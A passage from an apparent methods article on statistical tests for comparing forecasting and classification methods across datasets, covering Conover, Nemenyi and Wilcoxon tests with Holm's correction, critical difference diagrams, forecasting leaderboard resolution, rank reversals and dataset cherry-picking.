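Conover with Holm's correction (no fixed CD)
                   ====================
                                      ======

Nemenyi (CD = 1.25)
                   =========================

A = both tuned, B = m tuned, C = cf tuned, D = plain C4.5
```

The first diagram suggests that tuning m helps and that tuning cf does nothing. The second is inconclusive about the cf version, and the third doesn't support any advice about tuning. All three diagrams use the same data, ranks and significance level, and differ only in the test.

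### Why Conover's critical difference is smaller

The Nemenyi test's critical difference (1.25) is larger than the uncorrected Conover test's (0.85) mostly because of the multiplier. The Nemenyi test uses 2.569, which allows for six pairs, while the uncorrected Conover test uses 2.02, the value for a single pair. If the Nemenyi test used 2.02 with its own standard error of 0.488, its critical difference would be 0.99.

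The step from 0.99 to 0.85 comes from the standard error. In a table without ties, the squared standard error in Conover's test is the Nemenyi value multiplied by

(N(k − 1) − χ²) / ((N − 1)(k − 1))

where χ² is the Friedman statistic. If the methods are equivalent, χ² is k − 1 on average, and at that value the factor is exactly 1. A larger χ² makes the factor smaller. It reaches zero when every dataset ranks the methods in the same order, because then no variation remains after removing the differences between methods.

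For Demšar's table, the tie-corrected χ² of 10.23 gives a variance factor of 31.77/39, or 0.815. The ties multiply the variance by a further 0.907, for a total factor of 0.739. The standard error is therefore multiplied by √0.739, or 0.86, and falls from 0.488 to 0.419.

The adjustment makes sense because the Nemenyi standard error is correct when all the methods are equivalent and any of them can come first or last. When some methods are clearly better, they rarely rank near the bottom, so ranks vary less from dataset to dataset than the Nemenyi formula assumes. Its threshold is then too high for pairs of methods whose difference is still in doubt.

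### Adding a method that always comes last

Conover's adjustment can also shrink the estimated variance too much. Suppose a researcher adds a fifth method to Demšar's table and it comes last on all 14 datasets. The ranks of the original four methods don't change, so neither do the gaps between them. N·A − ΣR² stays at 672.5, because a method with the same rank in every row adds nothing to it. But the divisor grows from 13 × 3 = 39 to 13 × 4 = 52, so the estimated variance falls by a quarter.

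The table also shows the effect of a sixth method that always comes behind the fifth.

| Methods in the pool | Conover's CD, uncorrected | Nemenyi CD | Pairs among the original four that differ under Conover with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 2.02 | 4 |

Adding the useless methods raises the threshold for finding a difference among the original four under Nemenyi's test and lowers it under Conover's. Conover's threshold still falls with Holm's correction, even though the correction has to allow for 15 pairs instead of six. With two useless methods added, the corrected Conover test gives the same bars for C4.5 as the uncorrected test did with four methods.

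Neither change reflects new information about the original four methods. For one pair, the cf version and the version with both parameters tuned, the standard error of the average rank difference can be calculated directly from the 14 differences, one per dataset. It is 0.429, and adding methods that rank below both doesn't change it. Conover's pooled value is close to that with four methods, at 0.419, but falls to 0.363 with five and 0.325 with six. It falls because the pooled estimate assumes that every method's rank is equally variable, and the rank of a method that always comes last doesn't vary.

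Forecasting studies often include baselines such as a naive forecast or a forecast of the overall mean. A researcher who uses Conover's test should decide before seeing the results whether to rank these baselines with the other methods, and can report their errors separately if not.

### Whether a prior Friedman test is protection enough

Conover and Iman proposed their rule as the second of two stages. If the Friedman test rejects, each pair gets an ordinary test at the 5% level. They saw this as a compromise between low-power one-step procedures and unrestricted testing of every pair. They supported it with earlier simulations of tests on means and of Kruskal–Wallis procedures, in which the strictest corrections missed many real differences.

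The Friedman test in the first stage protects against false differences when all the methods are equivalent, because it then rejects only 5% of the time. It is also enough when there are only three methods. If one of them is different, only one pair of equivalent methods is left, and a single test at 5% needs no correction.

With four or more methods, the protection can fail. Suppose four of five methods are equivalent and the fifth always comes last. Given enough datasets, the Friedman test is certain to reject because of the fifth method, and the six pairs among the other four are then tested without protection. The table gives the probability of finding at least one false difference among those four, using a normal approximation for many datasets.

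| Test on all five methods | Probability of a false difference among the four equivalent ones |
|---|---|
| Conover, uncorrected | 33% |
| Conover with Holm's correction | 10% |
| Nemenyi | 0.5% |

About 20 of the 33 percentage points come from testing six pairs at 5% each, and the rest come from the standard error, which is 13% too small. Holm's correction removes most of the problem, but the false positive rate is still twice the intended level. The Nemenyi test's rate is only a tenth of the intended level, which reduces its power.

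Conover and Iman wrote that the 5% level in the second stage "has no real probabilistic meaning", because its tests take place only after a significant first stage. They called the second stage a yardstick for separating treatments rather than a hypothesis test in the usual sense. Later users often report the test's p-values without that qualification.

Their simulations do not settle this for forecasting comparisons. They ran 1,000 trials in each of 12 conditions, with four groups of seven to ten observations. In the conditions with real differences, the test declared between 1.9% and 3.3% of identical pairs different, below 5%. But each of those conditions contained only one pair of identical populations, so there was never a larger set of equivalent methods that the second stage could wrongly divide. They simulated only the Kruskal–Wallis version and gave just the equations for the Friedman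 version.

Pereira, Afonso and Medeiros (2015), in *Overview of Friedman's test and post-hoc analysis*, simulated tests that follow the Friedman test, using discrete distributions that biologists use for counts. Fisher's least significant difference and Tukey's test, both computed on ranks, were the most liberal, meaning that they declared differences most readily. Fisher's test on ranks is Conover's test under another name, and Tukey's is close to Conover's test with a correction from the Studentized range. This fits the calculation above, in which a correction for multiple pairs reduces false differences without bringing them down to the chosen level. The exact rates may not carry over to forecast errors, which differ from wildlife counts.

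### Choosing a correction

Conover's textbook example, which StatsDirect works through, shows how much this choice can matter. Twelve home owners each ranked four types of grass, and the Friedman test rejects with p = 0.036. Without correction, Conover's test shows grass 1 to be significantly worse than grass 2 (p = 0.015) and grass 3 (p = 0.023). With Holm's correction, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0083, so neither difference is significant. The Nemenyi test shows no significant differences either.

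Sometimes the correction doesn't change the conclusion. Real Statistics, a site with statistical add-ins for Excel, warns that Conover's test doesn't control the family-wise error rate. In its comparison of three wines over 12 blocks, white and rosé differ with p = 0.0127, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for three pairs (threshold 0.0167). The Nemenyi p-value for the same pair is 0.0497.

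Software offers several corrections, and they disagree only slightly on Demšar's table.

| Correction applied to Conover's p-values | Pairs that differ | Effective CD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.85 |
| Studentized range | 2 | 1.08 |
| Holm | 2 | Depends on the data |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2 | Depends on the data |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 1.17 |

Holm's procedure is the best default because its guarantee holds however the tests are related. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets, gives this reason for using it, since p-values from the same datasets are correlated. The study calls its correction Holm–Šidák, a variant with slightly higher thresholds (0.0085 instead of 0.0083 for the first of six pairs), but the argument applies most directly to Holm's original version. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of false results among the reported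 differences instead of the chance of any false one. Demšar considers it less suitable here because the researcher must first decide what share is acceptable.

Correcting for the number of pairs does not fix a standard error that is too small. If the pool contains methods that are far better or worse than the rest, a test that uses only the two methods being compared is safer, because the other methods' errors do not enter the calculation. The usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher takes the difference in error on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. For plain C4.5 and the version with m tuned, Demšar gets sums of 93 and 12 on 14 datasets. The difference is significant at 5% because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21.

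*Beyond IID* applies this test with Holm's correction to all 351 pairs of its 27 methods, and 260 pairs (74%) differ significantly. In the electricity study, Neupane uses Conover's test to supplement the Nemenyi test, which is conservative with 24 configurations. He compares the best-ranked configuration with each of the 23 others, also with Holm's correction. Because he chose that configuration based on the results, a strict correction would account for all 276 pairs.

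The Wilcoxon test also has drawbacks. It gives more weight to datasets with larger differences, so the errors must first be put on a common scale. With raw MAE values, CIF 2016 would always get the largest weight. Like the sign-flipping test described earlier, the Wilcoxon test is also limited in small tables. With seven datasets, it can never detect a difference among six pairs after Holm's correction. Conover's test can, but only because it also uses the other methods to estimate the variation, which is where its assumption matters most.

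For a pool of methods of broadly similar quality, Conover's test with Holm's correction is a reasonable compromise between the Nemenyi test and uncorrected testing. Uncorrected testing is harder to justify, particularly if the result will be a list of winners. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses uncorrected Conover tests to form "top groups" of methods that detect inputs unlike a model's training data, and compares them with Holm-adjusted groups in an appendix. A less strict test makes the top group smaller, which looks more decisive but can exclude methods as good as the leader. For C4.5, the top group has two members without correction, three with Holm's correction and four under the Nemenyi test.

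### What software does by default

The same table gives different results in Python and R with default settings. The Conover–Friedman function in scikit-posthocs applies no correction by default, so it gives four significant pairs for Demšar's table. The usual R function, whose code is in Pohlert's *Conover's All-Pairs Comparisons Test for Unreplicated Blocked Data*, corrects with the Studentized range by default and gives two.

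The R default rejects too often in small tables because it uses the Studentized range with infinite degrees of freedom, as if the variance of the ranks were known exactly. With four methods on five datasets there are only 12 degrees of freedom, so the 5% critical value should be 4.20 instead of 3.63. Using 3.63 gives a test at a level of about 10%. Holm's correction in the same function avoids the problem because the code then uses the t distribution with the right degrees of freedom.

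Terpilowski advises users in the manual to control the family-wise error rate when they make multiple comparisons, and several of his examples use Holm's correction. But the tutorial on critical difference diagrams runs Conover's test without a correction. It simulates 30 scores for each of eight models and suggests that such scores could come from a 30-fold cross-validation. Anyone who copies this code for a real study with eight models gets 28 uncorrected comparisons. Real folds would also come from a single dataset and share most of their training data, so their scores would be dependent.

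For the tutorial's ranks, Conover's critical difference is 0.42 ranks, compared with 1.92 for the Nemenyi test. Conover's value is much smaller because the simulated models differ strongly, which gives a Friedman statistic of 186.9 out of a possible 210.

The manual's description of the diagram doesn't fit that formula. It describes models 7 and 8 as not significantly different, but their average ranks are 0.73 apart, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007. The description would fit a threshold between 1.13 and 1.27 ranks, so it may come from an older version of the calculation. Users can check their installed version on Demšar's table, where comparing the plain algorithm with the one that has both parameters tuned should give a p-value of 0.0077.

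The package's drawing function takes the average ranks and a matrix of p-values as separate inputs, so it can draw positions from any calculation and bars from any test. The forecasting tool spotforecast2, as described in its guide *Evaluating a Forecasting Campaign*, uses only this function from the package. It places each forecaster at its mean MAE instead of its average rank and draws the bars from paired t-tests with Holm's correction.

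The result looks like a critical difference diagram, and the guide calls it "Demsar-style", but it uses no ranks, Friedman test or Conover test. The paired t-test and the axis are consistent, since both use mean errors. The corrected default is also better than the one in scikit-posthocs. But one bad period can move a forecaster a long way along the axis. The guide's example uses 40 consecutive hours as rows, though it recommends days for real use. Forecast errors for successive hours of electricity load tend to be similar, which makes the p-values too small.

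### A benchmark whose top three separated later

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, uses the Friedman test followed by Conover's test to compare eight ways of producing 90% prediction intervals. Conformal prediction turns point forecasts into intervals based on the size of a forecaster's past errors. All eight methods build intervals around the same automatic ARIMA forecasts, up to 12 months ahead, for more than 3,000 monthly sales series.

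Its diagrams rank the methods by the Winkler score. For a 90% interval, this is the interval's width, plus 20 times the distance from the outcome to the interval if the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 if the outcome is 110, and 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 if it is 125. Lower scores are better, so a method cannot do well by making its intervals very wide or very narrow.

The first diagram showed no significant difference among the top three methods: MSCP, which sets the interval width separately for each month ahead; ACI, which widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit; and the ARIMA model's own intervals. All three were significantly better than some of the other methods. With more series, MSCP ranked first, the ARIMA intervals second and ACI third.

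The number of series in the table only affects how well the test can detect a difference between methods. It has no effect on how well a method would do for a firm with 50 products, so if MSCP is better on average, it is the better choice for that firm too. The first diagram therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that the three methods are comparably useful on smaller datasets.

The second diagram also needs some caution. Adding data because the first test found no significant difference makes a false positive more likely. If the larger table contains the original series and is twice as long, two equivalent methods will differ significantly at the 5% level in at least one of the two diagrams about 8% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of series in advance or by testing the leading methods only on the new series. The study doesn't mention a correction for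 multiple pairs, but the second diagram compares only three methods, so a prior Friedman test gives enough protection there.

As in the M4 example, a table with this many rows can lead the test to find significant differences between methods that perform almost equally. With three methods and 3,000 series as rows, Conover's critical difference is at most about 0.05 ranks. The study describes the average ranks of the second and third methods as only slightly higher than MSCP's. The order probably holds for sales series like these, but a firm deciding whether to switch from the intervals its ARIMA software already provides would need to know how much the Winkler scores differ.

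## How many datasets are needed, and how added methods change the order

Suppose method A has a lower error than method B on three of five datasets. With only these two methods in the comparison, A has an average rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6. Now add methods C and D, which both finish behind A and B on the three datasets that A won, and between B and A on the other two. B's average rank stays at 1.6 but A's rises to 2.2, so B now leads even though the forecasts of A and B haven't changed.

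| | A, pool of two | B, pool of two | A, pool of four | B, pool of four | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Datasets 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average rank** | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

On each dataset, two methods' ranks differ by one plus the number of methods that finish between them. Adding C and D widens each of B's two wins over A from one place to three, but leaves A's three wins over B at one place each. With five datasets, neither A's lead before the addition nor B's lead after it is close to significant, but a table with the best average rank in bold would show a different winner.

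In Neupane's household electricity study, the ensemble has a slightly better average rank than Chronos-2 for forecasts up to seven days ahead (3.55 against 3.74), but Chronos-2 has the lower scaled CRPS in 23 of the 38 houses (61%). The ensemble's lead in average rank amounts to about seven places over all the houses. Chronos-2 gains at least one place in each of its 23 wins, so the ensemble's 15 wins must add up to at least 30 places. Other models must therefore finish between the two in many of those 15 houses. Someone choosing between only these two models would pick the ensemble by average rank but Chronos-2 by head-to-head count.

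### How other methods affect the test for a pair

Tests on average ranks also depend on which methods are in the pool. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) argue in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that researchers should stop using these tests to compare pairs of methods. Their criticism covers the Nemenyi test and others that divide the gap between two average ranks by √(k(k + 1)/(6N)), for k methods and N datasets. Adding a method can change the gap, and it increases the divisor.

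Their first example has two algorithms on 20 datasets. A has an accuracy of 50% and B of 80% on ten datasets, and the figures are reversed on the other ten. The sign test, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test all give a p-value of 1. Then three more algorithms are added. All three rank between B and A on the first ten datasets. On the other ten, two of them beat both A and B, and one loses to both. A's average rank is now 4.0 and B's is 2.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.40, so the average-rank test finds a significant difference between two algorithms with the same overall results. Conover's test would find it too, because it uses the same average ranks and its uncorrected critical difference here is only 0.65.

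One argument for counting places this way is that the number of methods finishing between two others roughly measures how far apart they are, and a method that often comes last in a broad pool probably has a real weakness. The measure fails in this example because A and B are always 30 percentage points apart, whichever is ahead.

A reviewer suggested to Benavoli and colleagues how the problem could arise in practice. A researcher compares a new method with an existing method B and includes several weaker variants of the new method. When the new method beats B, the variants often do too, so B ranks several places lower. When B wins, it ranks only one place above the new method. With three variants that always rank directly behind it, the new method has a better average rank than B if it beats B on more than one dataset in five. Forecasting papers often include such variants, as smaller versions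 of a model or versions with one component removed.

The second example shows the opposite error. B is better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other algorithms are far better than both. On 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, but the test on average ranks detects it only 4.6% of the time. With five methods, two average ranks must differ by 0.98 to be significantly different, even without a correction for multiple pairs. The three strong algorithms never finish between A and B, so the average ranks of A and B can differ by at most 1, and they differ by 0.98 or more only if B wins on all 20 datasets. Adding methods that always come last raises the Nemenyi threshold in the same way.

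The third example uses real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two of them, hidden naive Bayes and naive Bayes, in each of the ten possible pools of four that include both. The difference was significant in only seven pools, although each classifier's accuracies were the same in all ten. The Wilcoxon test gives this pair a p-value of 0.0002 in every pool.

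Benavoli and colleagues also warn that tests on average ranks do not guarantee their family-wise error rate when only some of the methods are equivalent. In the earlier example, where one method always came last, the Nemenyi test's rate was 0.5%, far below 5%, but the rate can also be too high. Suppose three of ten methods are equivalent, and each finishes ahead of the other seven on a random half of the datasets and behind them on the rest. With many datasets, the Nemenyi test would find a false difference among the three about 7% of the time.

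### Changing the pool to change the result

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* how a researcher could exploit this, deliberately or by accident. They use published accuracies on 108 datasets for time-series classifiers, which assign whole series to categories.

In one demonstration, replacing the classifier ResNet with STSF reversed the order of two other classifiers in the pool, DrCIF and InceptionTime, by average rank. The difference between them also changed from not significant to significant. ResNet is a weaker relative of InceptionTime, and STSF is a weaker relative of DrCIF, so InceptionTime and DrCIF each ranked higher when their own weaker relative was in the pool.

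In a second demonstration, they simulated weakened variants by mixing a classifier's accuracies with those of a much weaker one. Adding a weakened TS-CHIEF to the pool put the original TS-CHIEF ahead of DrCIF, while adding a weakened DrCIF instead put the original DrCIF ahead and made the difference between the two originals significant. Reporting ablations of a new method but none of its competitors gives the new method the same advantage.

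### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, either the sign test or the more powerful Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences in error are distributed symmetrically when the methods are equivalent, which the sign test does not need. Combined with Holm's correction, the usual procedure has four steps:

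1. Run the Friedman test on the whole pool, and stop if it does not reject.
2. For each of the m = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, take the difference in error on every dataset and run the Wilcoxon test.
3. Apply Holm's procedure to the m p-values, with 0.05/m as the first threshold.
4. Place the methods at their average ranks and draw a bar over each group in which no pair differs.

This is also standard practice for time-series classifiers, according to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026). In forecasting, Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues applied it to all 3,003 series of the M3 competition in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023). They ranked the methods by MASE on each series, and their own model was significantly better than every other method in the diagram. Its mean MASE was 1.30, against 1.39 for Theta, the best original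 entry. They compared only methods that treat each series separately, so no shared model connects the results on different series, although the same economic events can still affect several series. The result applies to series like those of M3, which are mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly.

Neupane's follow-up Wilcoxon tests across the 38 houses, with Holm's correction, detect much smaller differences than the Nemenyi test, whose critical difference is 5.90 ranks. One day ahead, Chronos-2 has an average rank of 4.66 and the ensemble has 5.39. This difference of 0.73 ranks is significant under the Wilcoxon test, as are the differences between Chronos-2 and each of the other 22 configurations. At seven days, the ensemble does not differ significantly from Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-Bolt. All three comparisons have an adjusted p-value of 0.51, because under Holm's procedure an adjusted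 p-value cannot be lower than an earlier one. The smallest uncorrected p-value must be 0.51/3, or 0.17, so these pairs would not differ significantly even without the correction.

### How the pool still affects the result

The Wilcoxon p-value for a pair of methods does not depend on the other methods, but Holm's threshold does. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues publish the p-values for five classifiers. The table applies Holm's procedure to them with and without the classifier ROCKET to show how much one method can matter.

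| Pair | Wilcoxon p | Threshold with all five | Threshold without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair that includes ResNet | 0.0001 or less | 0.0050 to 0.0071 | 0.0083 to 0.0125 |
| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | – |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | Not reached | 0.0500 |
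| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.1549 | Not reached | – |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | Not reached | – |

With all five classifiers, the procedure stops at the comparison between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime, leaving four pairs without a significant difference. Without ROCKET, every remaining pair differs significantly. The tests on the other classifiers don't use ROCKET's accuracy, but its two inconclusive pairs make the thresholds for the rest stricter.

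Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured this effect by adding four of 19 other classifiers to a fixed group of four. The 3,876 possible choices produced four different patterns of significance within the fixed group, and the most common pattern appeared in 1,876 cases, or 48%. They point out that a researcher could make a new method look no worse than the best existing one by adding methods until the difference between the two stops being significant.

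The Multiple Comparison Matrix, an alternative to the critical difference diagram, is a grid with one cell per pair of methods. Each cell gives the mean difference in performance, the wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For MultiROCKET and ROCKET, the cell shows a mean difference of 0.0119 in accuracy, 63 wins, 10 ties, 35 losses and p = 0.0023. These entries stay the same whichever other methods are in the grid, so readers can compare them across studies. The matrix orders methods by mean performance, so adding or removing a method doesn't change the order of the others. Mean performance works for accuracy, which always lies between 0 and 1, but forecasting comparisons would need scaled errors, since one dataset can dominate a mean of raw errors.

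Leaving out the correction is harder to defend. If a matrix compares 24 equivalent methods, about 14 of its 276 pairs will have a p-value below 0.05 on average. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reply that the p-value should describe the strength of a difference on the benchmark, without any claim about new data. They add that a proper correction would have to count every variant that the developers tried and discarded, which nobody can do in practice. Both points are reasonable, but readers will still treat a bold cell as a finding. Publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected result, for a pool of methods fixed in advance, keeps the benefits of both. The *Manual* of one package for drawing critical difference diagrams recommends the Bonferroni correction to users who do not want one pair's result to depend on the results of others, though it will still depend on the number of pairs.

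The bars can also mislead, because a method may differ significantly from a close neighbour on the axis but not from one further away, as *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1* (2017) describes. This happens in Neupane's seven-day results. The ensemble, at 3.55, differs significantly from the version that also uses weather data, at 4.95, but not from Chronos-Bolt, at 5.13. A bar from the ensemble to Chronos-Bolt would wrongly show no significant difference between the ensemble and the weather version.

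According to the documentation of *plot_significance*, a plotting function in the Python time series library aeon, ordinary diagrams end the bar at the first method that differs, while this function leaves a gap for that method and continues the bar. In an ordinary diagram, two methods may therefore lack a common bar even though they don't differ significantly. The function's default significance level is 10%, so a user who wants the usual 5% must set it.

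### How many datasets a comparison needs

With too few datasets, the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction cannot find any significant difference. The smallest possible p-value with N datasets is 2/2ᴺ, and it must be below Holm's first threshold of 0.05/m, where m is the number of pairs of methods compared. Four methods therefore need at least eight datasets, ten methods need 11, and 20 methods need 13.

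Detecting a realistic difference takes many more datasets. The table shows roughly how many independent datasets the sign test needs to detect a difference 80% of the time, depending on how often the better method wins.

| Share of datasets on which the better method wins | One planned comparison | One pair among ten methods (Bonferroni correction) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 45 |
| 70% | 50 | 105 |
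| 60% | 200 | 430 |
| 55% | 800 | 1,700 |

The Wilcoxon test usually needs somewhat fewer datasets because it also uses the relative sizes of the differences. Still, a typical study with fewer than ten datasets can detect a difference only when one method wins on almost every dataset.

Small gaps in average rank are even harder to confirm. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* ranked four forecasting options on 28 rows. The best combination of forecasts has an average rank of 1.786, and the static corrector has 1.893. The critical difference is 0.886, about eight times the gap. The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so it would take about 1,900 independent rows to reduce it to the size of the gap.

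### What six forecasting leaderboards can resolve

Sikder and Pillutla calculate the resolution of public leaderboards, meaning the smallest true difference that a 5% test on a leaderboard's datasets would detect with 80% probability. Their tool, Vernier, needs only a file with each entry's score on every evaluation unit. The largest leaderboard they examine is GIFT-Eval, which listed 128 forecasting systems on 7 September 2026 and orders them by average rank on MASE over 97 configurations.

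The 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, so the analysis uses clustered standard errors. The gap between two entries on the leaderboard is their average difference in rank across the configurations. An ordinary standard error would treat the 97 differences as independent. A clustered standard error subtracts the average from each difference, adds up the remainders within each dataset, and bases the uncertainty on those 28 sums. If a dataset's differences are all above or all below the average, its remainders add up to a large positive or negative sum. If the remainders vary independently, they partly cancel.

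In a small example, four datasets have two configurations each, with rank differences of 4 and 4, 2 and 2, −2 and −2, and 0 and 0. The average is 1. Treating the eight values as independent gives a standard error of 0.85. Clustering them by dataset gives 1.29, the same as using the four dataset averages, because the second configuration in each dataset adds no information.

Sikder and Pillutla use a version called CR2, which corrects for the small number of datasets. It also reduces the degrees of freedom, because a few datasets supply eight configurations each and others only one. Pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten have 11 to 17 degrees of freedom, whereas 28 equally weighted datasets would give 27. A pair's resolution is its standard error times the sum of two Student's t values, one for the 5% test and one for the 80% probability. Here the sum is about 3.0.

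| Places on GIFT-Eval | Gap in average rank | Standard error | p-value | p-value after Holm | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 1 | 9.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.53 | 2.94 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.07 | 2.29 | 0.98 | 1 | 6.80 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.036 | 0.33 | 1.74 |

The nine pairs of neighbouring methods in the top ten have a median gap of 0.91 rank places, while their median resolution, the smallest gap the datasets can detect, is 6.8. The whole top ten spans 11.0 places, less than twice that resolution. Of these pairs, only the methods in ninth and tenth place differ significantly, and their difference is no longer significant after Holm's correction.

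Detecting the median gap would take 1,342 datasets, 48 times as many as the leaderboard has, if new datasets vary as much as the existing ones. The relevant variation was 1.25 times as large on 25 groups of datasets from another benchmark, *fev-bench*, which would raise the number to about 2,100. No one is likely to assemble that many independent public datasets soon.

The test is reliable for average ranks. When Sikder and Pillutla resampled the 28 datasets with no true difference between entries, CR2 falsely detected a difference 5.2% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, a more common method, did so 6% to 10% of the time in simulations with correlated configurations.

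They repeated the analysis on five more leaderboards. The ratio in the table is the resolution divided by the median gap between neighbours, so a value above 1 means that the median gap is too small to detect reliably.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Independent sources | Ratio | Neighbouring top-ten pairs that differ, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 128 | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
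| *fev-bench* | 40 | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| *fev-bench*, 20-task version | 40 | 15 families of datasets | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 21 | 19 sources | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 43 | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, by series | 23 | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 23 | 23 domains | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

BOOM is the only leaderboard whose ratio of resolution to median gap is below 1, and only if every series counts as an independent source. Its resolution is then 0.20 ranks, and its median gap is 0.31. Grouping the series into 23 domains raises the resolution to 0.64 ranks, which suggests that the 2,554 series provide about as much evidence as 240 independent ones. That is still far more than the other leaderboards have. Even 0.64 may be too low for forecasting in general, because all of BOOM's data describe computer systems and one domain supplies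 44% of the rows.

*Beyond IID* separated 74% of all pairs of methods using 142 datasets. That share includes pairs that are far apart in rank, so it does not show that 142 datasets would be enough to separate ten closely matched top methods.

### Places that change without a new run

GIFT-Eval's order by average rank also depends on which other methods are submitted. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards and looked for pairs in the top ten that swapped places although neither entry's results had changed. They found 43 reversals: 20 on GIFT-Eval, 13 on TIME, eight on Chronos Benchmark II and two on *fev-bench*. These occurred in 31 of 226 updates.

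On 7 September 2026, GIFT-Eval added three entries, which reversed the order of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent. Their average ranks were 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 before the addition and 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15 after it. Adding variants of a single model can also change the order of other models. When GIFT-Eval added five sizes of Toto-2.0 together in April 2026, Migas-1.0 fell from seventh place to tenth and behind two entries it had been leading.

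Reversals are easy to produce on purpose. For each of the 128 displayed entries in turn, Sikder and Pillutla added a near-copy with every error one millionth larger. The order of the top ten changed in 42 cases. A claim to be third rather than fourth can therefore depend on somebody else's submission. The reversed pairs were nearly tied to begin with, so these changes do not mean that a clearly better system can fall behind a worse one.

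Larger leaderboards do not solve this problem. By 13 November 2026, GIFT-Eval listed 170 entries but still used the same 28 datasets. Its resolution had worsened from 6.8 to 17.3 rank places, and the median gap had fallen to 0.48. The resolution was therefore 36 times the gap, up from 7.5 times in September. This is probably because more entries crowd together near the top, so a small difference in error now covers many places.

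Scoring each entry only against a fixed baseline avoids the reversals, because a new entry cannot change the scores of existing ones. On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla used the geometric mean of each entry's error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. This rule also changes which systems count as the best. The leading tier (the leader and every entry that does not differ significantly from it) has three members by average rank and 17 by geometric mean. One entry is 43rd by average rank and seventh by geometric mean.

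All ten leaders by average rank are pipelines that select or combine forecasters for each series, and nine of them provide no code for reproducing their results. The larger tier includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model whose weights anyone can download. The evidence does not show that the pipelines are better than TimesFM-3, because which of them comes out ahead depends on the ranking rule.

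The geometric mean has its own weakness, because one dataset can dominate the comparison. In 28 of the 45 pairs among the top ten, a single dataset supplied more than half of the estimated variance, and CR2 found false differences about 16% of the time. The Wilcoxon test, applied to differences averaged within each dataset, found them 5.6% of the time. It gave a leading tier of 16 entries, so the size of that tier does not depend on CR2.

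Leaderboards also omit settings that affect the scores. Sikder and Pillutla reran four open models on 70 GIFT-Eval configurations, giving each model only the last 512 steps of history. The error rose by 15.3% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2% for Moirai-2.0, while the 2.7% rise for Chronos-Bolt was not significant. The errors of the top ten differ by only 11.8% on these configurations. The confidence intervals for the two largest effects start near 4%, so the effects may be smaller than that spread. Still, two fair evaluations could rank the same model very differently, and a standard error calculated across datasets would not include this difference.

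### How choosing datasets changes the winner

All these calculations assume that nobody chose the datasets to suit a method. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the effect of such a choice. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six neural, on 13 public datasets, ranked the methods by sMAPE on different subsets of the datasets, and recorded the best rank each method could reach.

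There are 715 ways to choose four datasets, reportedly the typical number in published studies, from a set of 13. Six of the 13 methods (46%) rank first for at least one of these choices, and ten (77%) can reach the top three. With three datasets, seven methods can rank first and 12 can reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduces the share of methods that can rank first by about 40%, but ten can still reach the top three.

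Choosing datasets selectively benefits methods with uneven results most. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, rank anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could present Informer as the best method on up to five chosen datasets, and TCN on up to six, in each case ahead of NHITS, a neural network with a much better overall record. ETS is steadier, with one of the two best median ranks and only one very poor result.

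These percentages show what a researcher could report, not how often anyone does. The 13 datasets come from at most eight sources, since three are from the M3 competition, three from M4, two from one tourism collection and two from the same set of electricity transformers. A study could therefore use four datasets and cover only two sources.

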